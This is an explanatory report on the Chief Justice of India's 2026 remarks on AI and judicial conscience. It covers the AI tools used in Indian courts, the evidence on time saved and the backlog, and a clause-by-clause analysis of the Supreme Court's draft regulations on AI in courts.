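# The Chief Justice of India on AI and judicial conscience

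## What did the Chief Justice say, and does it bind anyone?

Surya Kant, the Chief Justice of India (CJI), heads the Supreme Court and the country's judiciary. He took office on 24 November 2025 as the 53rd CJI, according to Newswav's *6 months as CJI, Justice Surya Kant looks beyond courtrooms*, and has often spoken since then about artificial intelligence (AI) in the courts. Indian courts use AI for legal research, translation and answering questions from the public, and the Supreme Court published draft rules on its use in June 2026. On 26 August 2026, the Chief Justice stated his own position: "Artificial intelligence may augment judicial reasoning, but it cannot substitute judicial conscience."

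The Chief Justice was speaking to Ulrich Herrmann, a presiding judge at the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases. They also discussed cross-border mediation, study visits and a possible memorandum of understanding between the two judiciaries. The report by the legal news service LiveLaw, *Indian & German Judiciaries Have Much to Learn From Each Other* (2026), gives these subjects at least as much space as AI.

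The main source for the passage on AI is The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026). It reports that the Chief Justice began by listing uses of AI: legal research, translating judgments into 16 languages, and a chatbot that citizens can ask about the status of a case or court procedure. He then said that these tools reduce repetitive work and do not determine judicial outcomes. The sentence about conscience followed.

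Anyone can check the list against the tools in service. It is harder to check whether the tools determine outcomes, because software might shape a decision that a judge still formally makes. The sentence about conscience is a claim about what judging requires, so inspecting the tools could not confirm or refute it.

Most legal research assistants and chatbots now run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to understand and produce language. They compose answers from patterns in that text, and an answer can look right but be false. This is usually called a hallucination. In a court, it might be a judgment that no court ever gave, with party names and a year.

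### Which words were his own?

The sentence on conscience is secure. Both outlets put it in quotation marks, and they differ only in that LiveLaw has "the judicial conscience".

The claim about outcomes is less well sourced. The New Indian Express paraphrases it, and LiveLaw does not report it. LiveLaw's closest line is that both sides thought decisions must ultimately remain with judges and legally authorised judicial officers, which is a view about who should decide and leaves open how the tools actually affect decisions. The closest direct quotation from the Chief Justice is an earlier one from Moscow, where he met the chairman of Russia's Supreme Court on 23 June. The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion". "Cannot" is more ambiguous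 than "do not", because it may mean that AI lacks the ability or that nobody may use it for this. He went on to say that the draft rules reflect the distinction, so he probably meant the second, at least partly.

The Chief Justice may not have spoken one of the passages attributed to him. Immediately after the word "conscience", The New Indian Express prints a summary of the draft rules that ends with "he said". It says the rules permit administrative uses such as scheduling, transcription and translation, and bar AI from assessing witness credibility, flight risk, recidivism or bail eligibility, and that a permanent body would supervise all of this. The summary is accurate, but it reads very much like a reporter's background paragraph. It has no opening quotation mark, although the paper uses one a few lines later when another quotation continues into a new paragraph, so a closing mark after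 "conscience" may have been left out by mistake. LiveLaw quotes the conscience sentence word for word but describes the safeguards in its own prose.

However, both outlets list the same four forbidden assessments in the same order, with witness credibility first, while the draft itself, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), puts credibility last. Two reporters summarising the rules separately would be unlikely to make the same change. They may have shared an agency report, but LiveLaw also includes many details that the newspaper lacks, such as the opening date of a new criminal senate in Leipzig, which suggests a prepared text from the meeting. The Chief Justice or his office therefore probably did bring up the draft rules that day. The wording inside the quotation marks is still not safe to quote as his, and it would take a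 recording or a transcript to settle what he said.

### What the office can and cannot do

India has a single hierarchy of courts. Nearly all cases begin at the lowest level, in the district courts or before the magistrates and civil judges under them. The 25 High Courts, each responsible for a state or a group of states and territories, hear appeals and supervise the courts below. The Supreme Court in New Delhi is at the top.

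The Chief Justice's power depends on which of his jobs he is doing. As a judge, he sits on a bench with colleagues who can outvote him, because his vote counts for no more than theirs. He has much more power as an administrator. He decides which judges hear which cases, is responsible for the Court's staff, and leads the collegium, the small group of senior judges that selects judges for the Supreme Court and the High Courts. Each High Court is run by its own chief justice, not by him, and controls the district courts beneath it.

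The Chief Justice's remarks to a visiting German judge bind no one, because they were neither a judgment nor a rule made by the Court. Article 141 of the Constitution requires every court in India to follow the law that the Supreme Court declares, but the Court declares law through the reasoning by which a bench decides a case. The Court can also make rules for its own practice, with the approval of the President of India. The remarks created no rule against a magistrate asking a chatbot to draft a bail order the next day, 27 August. Whether the magistrate would have broken some other rule depends largely on the High Court of that state. Some lower-court judges will follow the Chief Justice's views, but a judge may disregard them without committing a legal error.

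The Chief Justice's speech binds nobody, but he could use his administrative power to turn a good part of its content into rules for his own court. Under regulation 1 of the Supreme Court of India's draft, the rules begin to apply in the Supreme Court on a date that the Chief Justice of India appoints by a notice in the official gazette, and he may choose different dates for different provisions. He would also nominate all but two of the regular members of the supervising body.

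The Chief Justice of India's signature would bring the rules into force only in the Supreme Court. They would apply in each High Court, and in the courts and tribunals under it, only once that High Court's chief justice decided so. This is a serious limit given the examples in the August reports, because trial courts hear most witnesses and most bail applications. A ban on using AI to assess credibility or bail would therefore need 25 further decisions before it covered the country, and regulation 1 sets no deadline for any of them.

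The rules were still a draft when the Chief Justice met the German delegation. The Court had published them on 3 June and asked for comments by 20 June. (The Pioneer's report from Moscow misleadingly calls the draft "notified", but notification is the step that would bring the rules into force.) He has only until February 2027 to take that step himself, because he turns 65 that month and Supreme Court judges must retire at that age. His successor might not share his views.

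### A year of speeches

The August sentence restated a view Surya Kant had expressed since before he took office. On 9 November 2025, at a forum of commercial courts in New Delhi, he said that technology "must augment, not replace, the human mind's discernment" (The Week, *Judiciary exploring AI-based tools but tech must augment not replace human mind*, 2025). At a seminar in Bengaluru on 21 March 2026, he said he wanted AI to handle large volumes of records, find patterns in them and cut delays, but that the pronouncement of judgments "must remain firmly in human hands" (Rediff, *AI in Judiciary*, 2026). In Moscow he called the administration of justice a fundamentally human endeavour (Yadav, *Indian, Russian Supreme Courts sign MoU on best practices in tech*, 2026). In Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on 1 October, he repeated that decisions must stay with judges (webindia123, *AI can assist courts,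 but cannot replace judges*, 2026). Two days later, Business Standard reported that he wanted courts to embrace AI while protecting dignity, equality, liberty and fairness (*Balance AI-driven judicial transformation with constitutional values*, 2026).

Other Indian judges have made similar remarks. At a lawyers' association event on 6 August, the Chief Justice and Justice V. Mohana both described AI's role as a supporting one, as the news agency ANI reported in *Justice Vikram Nath* (2026). At the March seminar, the Chief Justice of the Karnataka High Court, Vibhu Bakhru, sounded less sure, asking whether AI would remain an aid or become a substitute that diminishes the role of judges.

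The Chief Justice has given different names to what AI lacks. In November 2025 he called it discernment, and described the law as a whole as "a reflection of human conscience". In March 2026 he said judges should rely on their reasoning, experience and analytical abilities. At a conference of judicial officers in Bengaluru on 18 April, the missing quality was "constitutional conscience", according to Rediff's *CJI Urges Caution On AI In Judiciary, Emphasises Human Element* (2026). But *CJI Surya Kant urges balance between AI use and human element* (2026), from the state broadcaster News On AIR, has "constitutional consciousness", which would mean something closer to an awareness of the Constitution than a moral sense. Telangana Today's *AI can't replace human judgment* (2026) quotes him as telling the Oxford Union in early June that AI was blind to "empathy, ethical discernment and deep contextual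 understanding". In August he spoke of judicial conscience, and in Samarkand of judicial acumen, which is a skill and has no particular connection with morality. He does not seem to be using a fixed term, so it would be risky to build a theory on the single word "conscience".

The April speech also seems to conflict with the August assurance about outcomes. The Chief Justice told the judicial officers that hallucinations "strike at the very foundation of the judicial process" and could "misdirect outcomes". He asked them to make sure that the judge within them stayed independent and "is not influenced by these technical tools". He treated influence on decisions as a real danger and made judges responsible for resisting it. The two statements can be reconciled if he meant AI platforms in general in April and, in August, a few tools that the courts had chosen for limited jobs. But both statements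 cover legal research, which he recommended as a good use of AI in the same April speech in which he warned about invented precedents.

After the Supreme Court published its draft rules on 3 June, the Chief Justice became more specific about what AI must not do. In earlier speeches he had left judgment, or the final stage of a case, to human beings. In Moscow he named tasks involving credibility, evidence and discretion, and connected them with the draft. On 10 June, at the Indian High Commission in London, he applied the idea to mediation, where a neutral person helps the parties to settle. Choudhury (2026) reports in *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* that he said AI could make mediation cheaper and more efficient, but warned against letting it replace human judgment or predict how a mediation would end.

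His tone on the use of AI has warmed, though unevenly. In February 2026 his bench remarked that drafting petitions with AI was "absolutely uncalled for". The remark was blunt and aimed at lawyers, but it was no more binding than a speech. Two months later, in Bengaluru, he was still warning about misleading pleadings and frivolous claims produced with AI, but he also told the judicial officers not to be "afraid" of it. He compared it to a case with complicated facts and difficult law, which a judge gives more thought and patience and takes satisfaction in deciding. The news site ThePrint found a positive note in another lecture from that month.

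In Britain in June, the Chief Justice sometimes sounded like a promoter of AI. In a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, he called it "a powerful instrument" for timely and accessible justice, provided that humans supervise it, according to The Tribune's *AI must remain accountable to constitutional values, democratic legitimacy and human dignity*. He also said there that AI, unlike earlier technologies, increasingly takes part in decisions that people used to regard as uniquely human. At Oxford, he said that work was under way on India's own AI ecosystem for the judiciary, according to LiveLaw.

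Speaking in Jaipur on 16 August about the national law universities, the Chief Justice rejected an outright ban on generative AI (systems that produce new text or images) and said that the legal profession could no longer remain a late adopter, as Asnani (2026) reports in *CJI Surya Kant bats for creative use of tech in law*. This is hard to reconcile with the bench's February remark, because students who learn to work with generative AI at law school will presumably want to draft petitions with it a few years later. The bench may have been objecting to drafts that nobody had checked, which would fit his insistence on independent verification in the April speech. But the February remark, as worded, was about drafting with AI and made no exception for careful lawyers.

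He spoke about law schools again in Hyderabad in November. He said a total ban on AI tools was neither practical nor wise, because they had become part of professional and academic life. He also said that no student should be found guilty merely because a machine says so, and the Hindi daily Jagran (2026) took its headline from that remark. For a university, this means that somebody has to look at an essay if software flags it. The speeches about courts are mostly vague about such practical consequences.

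## What does AI do in Indian courts, and does it save time?

In August, the Chief Justice listed legal research, translation and a chatbot for the public as uses of AI in the courts. Translation and the chatbot are in routine use at the Supreme Court. The government has built research tools for judges, but these were still being tested in the summer of 2026. The Chief Justice did not list transcription, which has spread to thousands of trial courts and probably affects delay more than the other three uses combined.

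### Translation

The Supreme Court writes its judgments in English, which a large share of litigants cannot read. Its translation software, SUVAS, produces draft translations in Indian languages. Translation committees in the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee quality, and the Supreme Court publishes the translations on a free website, according to *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau.

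Webindia123 reported that the Chief Justice, speaking in Samarkand on 1 October 2026, said the Court had published more than 83,000 translations in 18 languages. In August he had said 16 languages. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025), a written answer to Parliament from March 2025, already lists all 18, from Assamese to Urdu, so the Court had not added two since August. The most likely explanation is that a briefing note for the August meeting used an old figure, but this is a guess.

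The 83,000 are translations, so a judgment translated into ten languages presumably counts ten times. The average is about 4,600 per language, though Hindi very likely has far more than Garo or Khasi, which relatively few people speak. High Courts also translate their own judgments. The Allahabad High Court, which serves the state of Uttar Pradesh, had 100,000 judgments available in Hindi by October 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026).

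In September, Justice K.V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court described one of the translation software's mistakes, as Thyagarajan and Joshi (2026) report in *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’*. The Court says "leave granted" when it agrees to hear an appeal, but the software's Hindi version meant that a holiday had been approved. A reviewer who knows both languages and some law would catch this, but most of the intended readers would not, because they cannot read the original.

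One example cannot show how common such errors are. In another answer to Parliament, *AI in Legal System* (2025), the ministry listed translation accuracy among the challenges of using AI in courts but gave no error rate, and neither does the Press Information Bureau. The translation committees could produce a useful figure by counting the sentences their reviewers correct before publication.

Some High Courts are testing tools that translate local-language judgments into English, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm*. This is riskier than translating a finished judgment from English, where an error misleads readers but doesn't change the result. An appeal judge who reads a trial court's reasons in translation relies on the software to understand part of the case, so an error could affect the decision.

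### Research and case summaries

Judges do not yet use SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency, in their ordinary work, though it is often the first example people give of AI in Indian courts. It is meant to take in a case file, set out the facts and find relevant precedents. In March 2025, and again in August, the Ministry of Law and Justice called it experimental and said it might go into service once the Court had bought the specialised processors it needs. It was still experimental on 24 November 2026, according to a report in Jagran. Surveys often miss this. An overview from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026), for instance, lists SUPACE among the tools that Indian courts use.

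A newer tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), may reach judges first. Built by the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, it analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research material. The Press Information Bureau says it does not recommend outcomes or draft judgments autonomously. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that a law minister told Parliament on 31 July 2026 that LegRAA was in pilot testing. There was therefore little experience with official research tools when the Chief Justice gave his assurance about outcomes four weeks later.

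In the meantime, stenographers, typists and lawyers use commercial products such as ChatGPT and Perplexity for research and grammar, according to ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing*. Jagran reports that many judges use AI for research and for dictating orders. No translation committee or pilot team reviews a public chatbot's answers, so users have to check them themselves.

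The Chief Justice observed from the bench that AI was adding to the courts' workload, because staff now have to verify that AI-generated citations exist before a case can proceed (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026, *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*). His August remark about less repetitive work may have covered only the courts' own tools, but the registry also has to deal with the lawyers' tools.

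### Filing and public enquiries

Su-Sahayak, the chatbot on the Supreme Court's website, answers questions about case status, daily hearing lists, orders, judgments and online services. Its answers go directly to users, who can check most of the information elsewhere on the website. The chatbot may save a litigant a phone call or a journey, but it does not free any hearing time.

Before a case reaches a judge, the Supreme Court's registry (its administrative office) checks the papers for defects, such as a wrong format or a faulty annexure. The registry and IIT Madras, an engineering institute, have built a tool that reads filings and flags likely defects. Staff still decide whether to accept each filing. By March 2025 the registry had given a prototype to 200 advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, and asked for their comments. Eleven months later, the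 Press Information Bureau still described it as a pilot with a limited group. The Court and the institute are also testing software to correct the defects. The draft rules, as posted on the Calcutta High Court's website, classify checking for defects as administrative work.

### Transcription

Since 2023 the Supreme Court has used speech recognition to transcribe oral arguments before Constitution Benches, which have five or more judges and decide major constitutional questions. The software produces text almost in real time, people check it, and the Court publishes the transcript. In March 2025 the Court was considering transcripts for ordinary hearings on Thursdays, and by February 2026 it was gradually extending the system to regular hearing days.

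Later judges often read testimony only as the trial court's transcript records it. Many trial judges still write it down by hand while everybody waits. Arghya Bhattacharya, an engineer who co-founded the nonprofit Adalat AI (*adalat* means court), said in a talk recorded in Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025) that 90% of India's courts have no stenographer. He has a product to offer them, so the figure needs some caution, but the shortage is real. Takshashila Institution's *AI in Legal Processes and Prosecution Preparedness* (2025) also describes it, and adds that speakers have to slow down or repeat themselves so that the available stenographers can keep up.

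With Adalat AI, the judge or witness speaks into a microphone, and the judge corrects the transcript on screen. A registrar of the Karnataka High Court told ThePrint that the software also keeps the audio, so a typist can make corrections later without going back to the judge. By October 2025 more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states were using it. Bhattacharya gave this as 10–15% of the judiciary at one point in his talk and as 20% of courts at another. The figures may differ because 4,000 is about 15% of all trial judges' posts and about 20% of those that are filled.

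Kerala went furthest by requiring its district courts to record witness testimony with Adalat AI from 1 November 2025. If the system fails, a judge may switch only to a platform that the High Court's IT directorate has vetted. *Can AI Comprehend The Complexities Of Indian Courtrooms?* (Rizwan, 2025) reports that the High Court's AI policy also requires judicial officers to verify every transcript "meticulously". The time spent on verification reduces whatever time the software saves.

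The first trials in Malayalam, Kerala's main language, produced transcripts full of errors, and the company released a new version before the High Court made the tool compulsory. Its chief legal officer told ThePrint that the software stayed 95% accurate even when sceptical judges in Karnataka talked fast to defeat it. If he meant 95% of words, that leaves 15 to correct on a 300-word page. Most such errors are harmless, but Leah Verghese, a lawyer at the research organisation DAKSH, has warned of software transcribing the name "Noel" as "no". That mistake could reverse the meaning of a witness's answer.

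Verghese told Rizwan that speakers of dialects missing from the training data could have their words repeatedly misrepresented, and that Indian courts have no standard way to assess an AI tool before adopting it. Adalat AI does run its own tests. Bhattacharya said that lawyers who compared outputs blind preferred his company's 70–80% of the time. This compares the product with its competitors, but doesn't measure how many mistakes are left in the transcript, which a judge in Kerala would need to know.

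Besides transcription, Adalat AI offers a case management system that gives the judge the background of each case on the day's list. It has also built software that answers questions about long documents, such as a 1,000-page charge sheet, by highlighting passages. The choice of passages could influence a judge in a way that a plain transcript would not. The government's competing product, Digital Courts 2.1, combines case management with dictation and translation, and was in pilot testing in July 2026.

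Adalat AI has offered its software to Indian courts free, with money from foundations, accelerators and law firms, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Bhattacharya said that by October 2025 the judiciary in at least one state had begun to fund it. The American start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted it in August 2026, according to Bar and Bench's *Legal-tech nonprofit Adalat AI joins Y Combinator*. Verghese thinks that free tools can make a court dependent on a supplier that nobody audits. The government has set aside 536 million rupees for AI and other new technologies, less than 1% of the 72.1 billion rupees in the current phase of its court computerisation project.

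### How big is the backlog, and what causes it?

About 55 million cases were pending in India in April 2026, more than 180,000 of them for over 30 years, according to Pandit and Zaffar. *Supreme Court using AI, ML for efficiency* reports that the National Judicial Data Grid, the courts' public database, showed more than 46.5 million in the district courts around mid-2025. The Supreme Court had about 86,000. That leaves six million or more for the High Courts, though this estimate is very rough because the figures have different dates.

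SUVAS, Su-Sahayak and the defect tool are used mostly in the Supreme Court, which has fewer than two in every thousand pending cases. Even if they worked perfectly, the national backlog would hardly change, though they may be worth having for other reasons, such as letting people read a judgment in their own language.

The backlog is still growing. In 2024 the lower courts received 24.46 million new cases and finished 23.46 million, according to the Takshashila Institution, while the High Courts received 2.40 million and finished 2.26 million. At those rates India would never clear its backlog, though campaigners for court technology often say it would take about 300 years, a figure similar to a 2018 government estimate.

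India also has few judges. The India Justice Report, a ranking by civil-society groups, counted about 15 per million people in 2025, with roughly a fifth of district court posts and a third of High Court posts vacant. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a study of courts in Pakistan, reports about 220 judges per million in the European Union and about 80 in Brazil. Pakistan has below 20.

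Adalat AI's other founder, the lawyer Utkarsh Saxena, told ANI that delay has many causes and that manual, clerical work is "one big contributing factor", The Tribune reported. The National Judicial Data Grid records reasons for delay in some cases, and common ones include unavailable lawyers, absconding accused and missing witnesses, which transcription tools cannot fix.

It would be hard to quantify how much delay comes from clerical work, because the causes of delay affect one another. A judge in Patna told ThePrint about a witness in a forgery case who had come to court more than a dozen times without seeing a judgment, and who finally asked him to drop the case and walked out. The same judge sometimes has almost ten witnesses in one day and skips meals to hear them all, because he does not want to send home people who have travelled far. When a judge does run out of time and sends a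 witness home, the records show an adjournment, but they don't show whether faster recording might have prevented it, as it could not have done if the witness had never arrived.

### Has anyone measured the time saved?

Adalat AI has made the largest claims. Bhattacharya said in his Stanford talk that a judge who used to record three depositions a day could now record six to eight, and that across the country this would shorten cases by 30–50%, depending on the type and stage. The summary above the transcript says randomised controlled trials have demonstrated the increase in productivity, but Bhattacharya himself said the company was still running its trial.

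It is also doubtful that doubling the speed of depositions would halve the length of a case. Recording testimony is only one stage of a trial, and many cases spend most of their time waiting for the next hearing. The time saved in court would have to shorten that wait too.

The Patna judge said he used to dispose of four cases a day and now disposes of eight. He had been writing everything by hand, though in an earlier posting he had a stenographer and only needed to correct the drafts. A stenographer would therefore have given him part of the gain he got from the software, and a judge who already has a good stenographer should expect to gain less.

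*Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, from the research network J-PAL, describes a randomised test that is under way. A pilot in the state of Odisha randomly assigned 80 courtrooms either to receive Adalat AI or to continue as before, and a trial across a whole state is to follow. The researchers plan to count finished cases, adjournments and judgments, and to assess the quality of the judgments. The adjournment figures should be especially useful because they would show whether courts send fewer people home when recording is quicker. J-PAL gives no results from the pilot, and none appear to be public.

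The best measured evidence comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups to test JudgeGPT, an AI assistant they built for legal research and drafting. The first group received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. Districts with a larger share of judges from the first group finished more cases, and a district with the median share gained 6.3% over the average. Appeals did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality.

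The researchers assigned judges at random, but court records count finished cases by district, so the result depends on differences in how many trained judges each district happened to have. JudgeGPT also does a different job from Adalat AI. Judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting, so the experiment is a better guide to what LegRAA might do if it leaves the pilot stage. Judges with the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those with the general course, so without that training India could easily buy the software and miss the benefit.

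### What would half an hour a day do?

Suppose a tool saves a trial judge 30 minutes a day after all the checking. If the judge spends five hours a day in court, 240 days a year, and has 75 cases on the daily list (the midpoint of Bhattacharya's range of 50 to 100), each case gets four minutes on average. The extra half hour would allow seven or eight more hearings a day, or 1,800 a year.

If 20,000 trial judges finished the 23.46 million cases of 2024, each finished about 1,170, with roughly 15 hearings per case. At that rate, a judge with the 1,800 extra hearings would finish about 120 more cases a year. If every trial judge in India had the tool, they would finish 2.3 million more cases a year, or 5% of the cases pending in the district courts.

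This assumes that every saved minute goes into hearings and that lawyers and witnesses turn up for them. The table also shows what happens if only half the saved time is productive, and if only the 4,000 courtrooms that had Adalat AI in 2025 save any time.

| Minutes saved per judge per day | All trial judges, all time productive | All trial judges, half the time productive | 4,000 courtrooms, all time productive |
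|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2 million more cases a year | 0.6 million | 0.2 million |
| 30 | 2.3 million | 1.2 million | 0.5 million |
| 60 | 4.7 million | 2.3 million | 0.9 million |

India's lower courts fell one million cases behind in 2024, so AI would shrink the backlog only if it helped them finish more than one million extra cases a year. If it saved half an hour in every courtroom and half of that time was used productively, the courts would do little more than keep up with new cases. Saving a full hour in only 4,000 courtrooms would not be enough to shrink the backlog. If the Pakistani result held in every district in India, the courts would finish about 1.5 million more cases a year. The backlog would then fall by half a million a year, and the district courts would need most of a century to clear it.

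Filling the vacant posts would do more. If a fifth of the posts are empty, filling them would increase the number of trial judges by about a quarter, which in this example would add as much working time as saving every serving judge 75 minutes a day. The government could do both, and installing software is quicker than recruiting and training judges.

Larger savings would probably require AI to take over work that judges now do. Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court proposed this on 21 November 2026 (Roy, 2026, *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*). He would have AI systems handle procedural directions and applications for early hearings, and would set up AI courts, open round the clock, for divorces by mutual consent. Deciding who gets an early hearing is more than repetitive work, so the Chief Justice's August description of the tools would no longer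 apply.

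## What would the Supreme Court's draft rules allow and forbid?

Justice Bagchi, who proposed the AI courts, sits on the Supreme Court's AI Committee with Justice Viswanathan and its chair, Justice P.S. Narasimha, according to LiveLaw. The draft rules the committee published in June would not let AI grant a divorce by itself, because Regulation 20 makes a human judge "the determinative authority in all adjudicative decisions". The regulation covers orders as well as judgments, so a judge would probably have to decide each procedural direction too.

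The draft from the Supreme Court of India (2026) has 57 regulations and applies to any use of AI in the judicial or administrative work of courts, tribunals and statutory commissions. It followed several cases in which courts or lawyers relied on precedents that AI had invented, but it covers much more than that problem. It would require courts to look for ways to use AI while keeping AI out of their decisions, and many of the difficulties in its wording come from combining these two aims.

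### Human primacy and the push to adopt AI

Regulation 4 makes the use of AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". AI systems may only assist, and judicial officers alone have the final say on law, fact and justice. This is close to the Chief Justice's August position, put into legal language.

Regulation 8 places all responsibility on the officer who uses AI. If a decision is clearly wrong, illegal or harmful, the officer cannot blame the software, even if it was opaque or invented a precedent. Officers must treat AI output as advice and take "reasonable care" to verify it before using it. But nobody has to check an administrative tool's output in advance if the court's AI secretariat, the office that would run its AI policy day to day, has certified the tool as reliable. The officer responsible for a tool can also skip verification by writing down reasons.

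This waiver is the weakest part of the draft. The officer whose work it would lighten also decides whether to use it. The draft doesn't list acceptable reasons, require anyone to approve them, or give the parties a right to see them. An officer could give as a reason that there were 90 cases on the list that day. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes deleting the waiver. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, written for the Alternative Law Forum, would keep it but limit the grounds for using it.

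An officer who uses the waiver to skip the check is still responsible for the result. A judge must also still independently evaluate AI output on how to decide a case or what sentence to pass, because regulation 20 requires it and nobody may relax that requirement. But the waiver could cover a research note or a summary of the case file, where invented precedents are most likely to appear.

Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly. Every court must "actively seek opportunities" to use tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delay or make administration more efficient. A court that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. Under Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", courts should prefer adoption when other things are equal.

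The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) wants a more precautionary approach, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Mishra, Narain and colleagues at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi object that a court would have to justify rejecting an AI tool but not adopting one. They think this leaves it to the people affected to prove harm.

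Mishra and colleagues overstate the point a little. Under regulation 35, nobody may approve an AI system before receiving an assessment of its training data, its risks of bias and error, and its safeguards. The authority must also give reasons for approving or refusing any use that is not on the permitted list. The duty to seek out AI covers only tools with demonstrable benefits, and hardly any tool in Indian courts has published evidence of any. Mishra and colleagues themselves point out that nobody has published an evaluation of SUVAS or SUPACE. Read strictly, regulation 16 would require courts to do very little at the moment.

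Takshashila supports both regulations, arguing that failing to adopt useful tools also does harm, mainly because of the backlog. This is a fair argument for encouraging courts to try AI, but it doesn't justify requiring a court to give written reasons for refusing.

Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R also read regulation 16 as requiring individual officers to use AI. That seems wrong, because the duty falls on "every Court", and regulation 40 lets the officer supervising a system reject anything it produces. A judge who prefers to work without AI could probably do so.

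### What could courts use AI for?

Regulation 19 lists eleven groups of permitted uses, including transcription, translation, legal research, document summaries, chatbots for the public and the removal of names from judgments before publication. Each use needs advance written approval from a new apex body in the Supreme Court or an AI committee in a High Court. The opening words of the regulation also require nominated officers to supervise and verify every use on the list, although Mishra and colleagues complain that the draft requires human oversight of chatbots but not of legal research.

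The rule for transcription is stricter and requires a designated officer to review each transcript and certify that it is accurate. The draft also treats the recording of evidence as an adjudicatory function, so software that transcribes testimony could not get the exemption for certified administrative tools.

AI could also help with some sensitive tasks, such as deciding the order in which a court hears its cases and "judicial resource allocation", which the draft does not define. The phrase might mean sending clerks where they are needed or deciding which judge hears which case. In the Supreme Court, the Chief Justice assigns cases to judges, and Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* asks how AI would fit with that role. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate-on-record, told the publication that AI could make the allocation of cases more transparent. He also warned that the software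 would rely only on lawyers' pleadings, which are not always a fair account of the case.

AI could also assess courts' performance. Mishra and colleagues fear this would lead to profiling of individual judges, and they would limit the assessments to matters such as the number of pending cases.

The draft rules neither list drafting judicial orders among the permitted uses of AI nor ban it. Bar and Bench describes "drafting assistance" as permitted, but regulation 19 mentions only notices, summonses, standard forms and other administrative documents. A judge who wanted AI to draft an order would need specific approval, with recorded reasons. The drafters did consider the possibility, because their definition of a court process includes drafting.

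### How absolute are the prohibitions?

Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions and calls them "absolute and non-derogable". Under regulation 56, a chief justice may relax other rules for a particular court or AI system, but not these. Most of the nine nevertheless contain a condition.

| Prohibited use | What limits the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Training or testing AI on personal data | The authority may approve it, subject to data protection law |
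| Reaching a judicial outcome by algorithm | It applies only if the algorithm acts "alone" or the outcome rests "solely" on AI output |
| Adjudication or sentencing by AI | AI output may serve as advice if a human reviews it and decides |
| Risk scoring, including flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility and credibility | Nothing |
| Undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable AI | It applies only where the process may materially affect a party's rights or liberty |
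| Predicting the conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers | Nothing |
| Surveillance of judges, lawyers, litigants and others | Another law may specifically authorise it |
| Submitting AI output as independent evidence | Full disclosure makes it lawful |
| Anything that may compromise confidential deliberations or independent decisions | Nothing |

The prohibition on training AI with personal data is the oddest, because an official can lift it by giving approval. This matters because court files hold medical records, details of family disputes and the names of victims. Mishra and colleagues would forbid using court data to train outside companies' models until the courts have a full data policy.

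The ban on outcomes reached by algorithm depends almost entirely on the word "alone". The draft defines algorithmic decision-making so broadly that it includes using an algorithm's output merely to "inform" a decision, as a judge does when reading an AI-written research note. The draft doesn't specify how much the judge must add, beyond requiring "independent judicial evaluation" of AI output on adjudication and sentencing. A judge who glanced at a proposed finding and signed it would be breaking that rule, but it would be hard to prove. National Law University, Jodhpur suggests requiring any order that relies on AI to show that the judge independently applied the law to the facts.

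### Why allow advice on sentences but ban risk scores?

The drafters evidently expected AI to produce advice on sentencing, because regulation 20 sets out how judges must treat it. Regulation 19 does not list such advice, so a court would need specific approval for it. The draft rules do not forbid that approval, and two committees of the apex body would be responsible for developing AI to assist in adjudication.

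The draft bans risk scoring without exception. It defines this as giving a person a number or category that estimates how likely they are to do something in the future. Judges could not use such a score even as one factor among many. An approved AI system could therefore advise a judge to imprison a man for ten years, but no system could advise on whether to release the same man on bail before his trial.

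One reason to treat risk scores and sentencing tools differently is that a risk score is a guess about what a person will do, while a sentencing tool could simply report what courts have imposed for similar crimes. But some of those past sentences were longer because judges expected the person to reoffend. A system trained on them might therefore build an estimate of risk into its recommendation without showing a score.

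Regulation 16 makes this harder by forbidding AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", another term that the draft does not define. A recommended sentence based on past cases is very close to a prediction of what a judge would impose, though the committee probably had in mind software that forecasts who will win. National Law University, Jodhpur would confine the ban to predictions of liability or legal findings and expressly allow forecasts of delays and caseloads. Even then, it would be unclear whether a sentence counts as a legal finding.

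Mishra and colleagues argue that a chief justice could relax the ban on outcome prediction, because the ban is in regulation 16 and the power to relax rules excludes only regulation 20. They seem to have missed the end of regulation 56, which also forbids any relaxation that violates the general principles in Chapter II, where regulation 16 appears. They are right that the ban belongs in regulation 20, but the reason is that the special remedy for harmed parties covers only breaches of that regulation.

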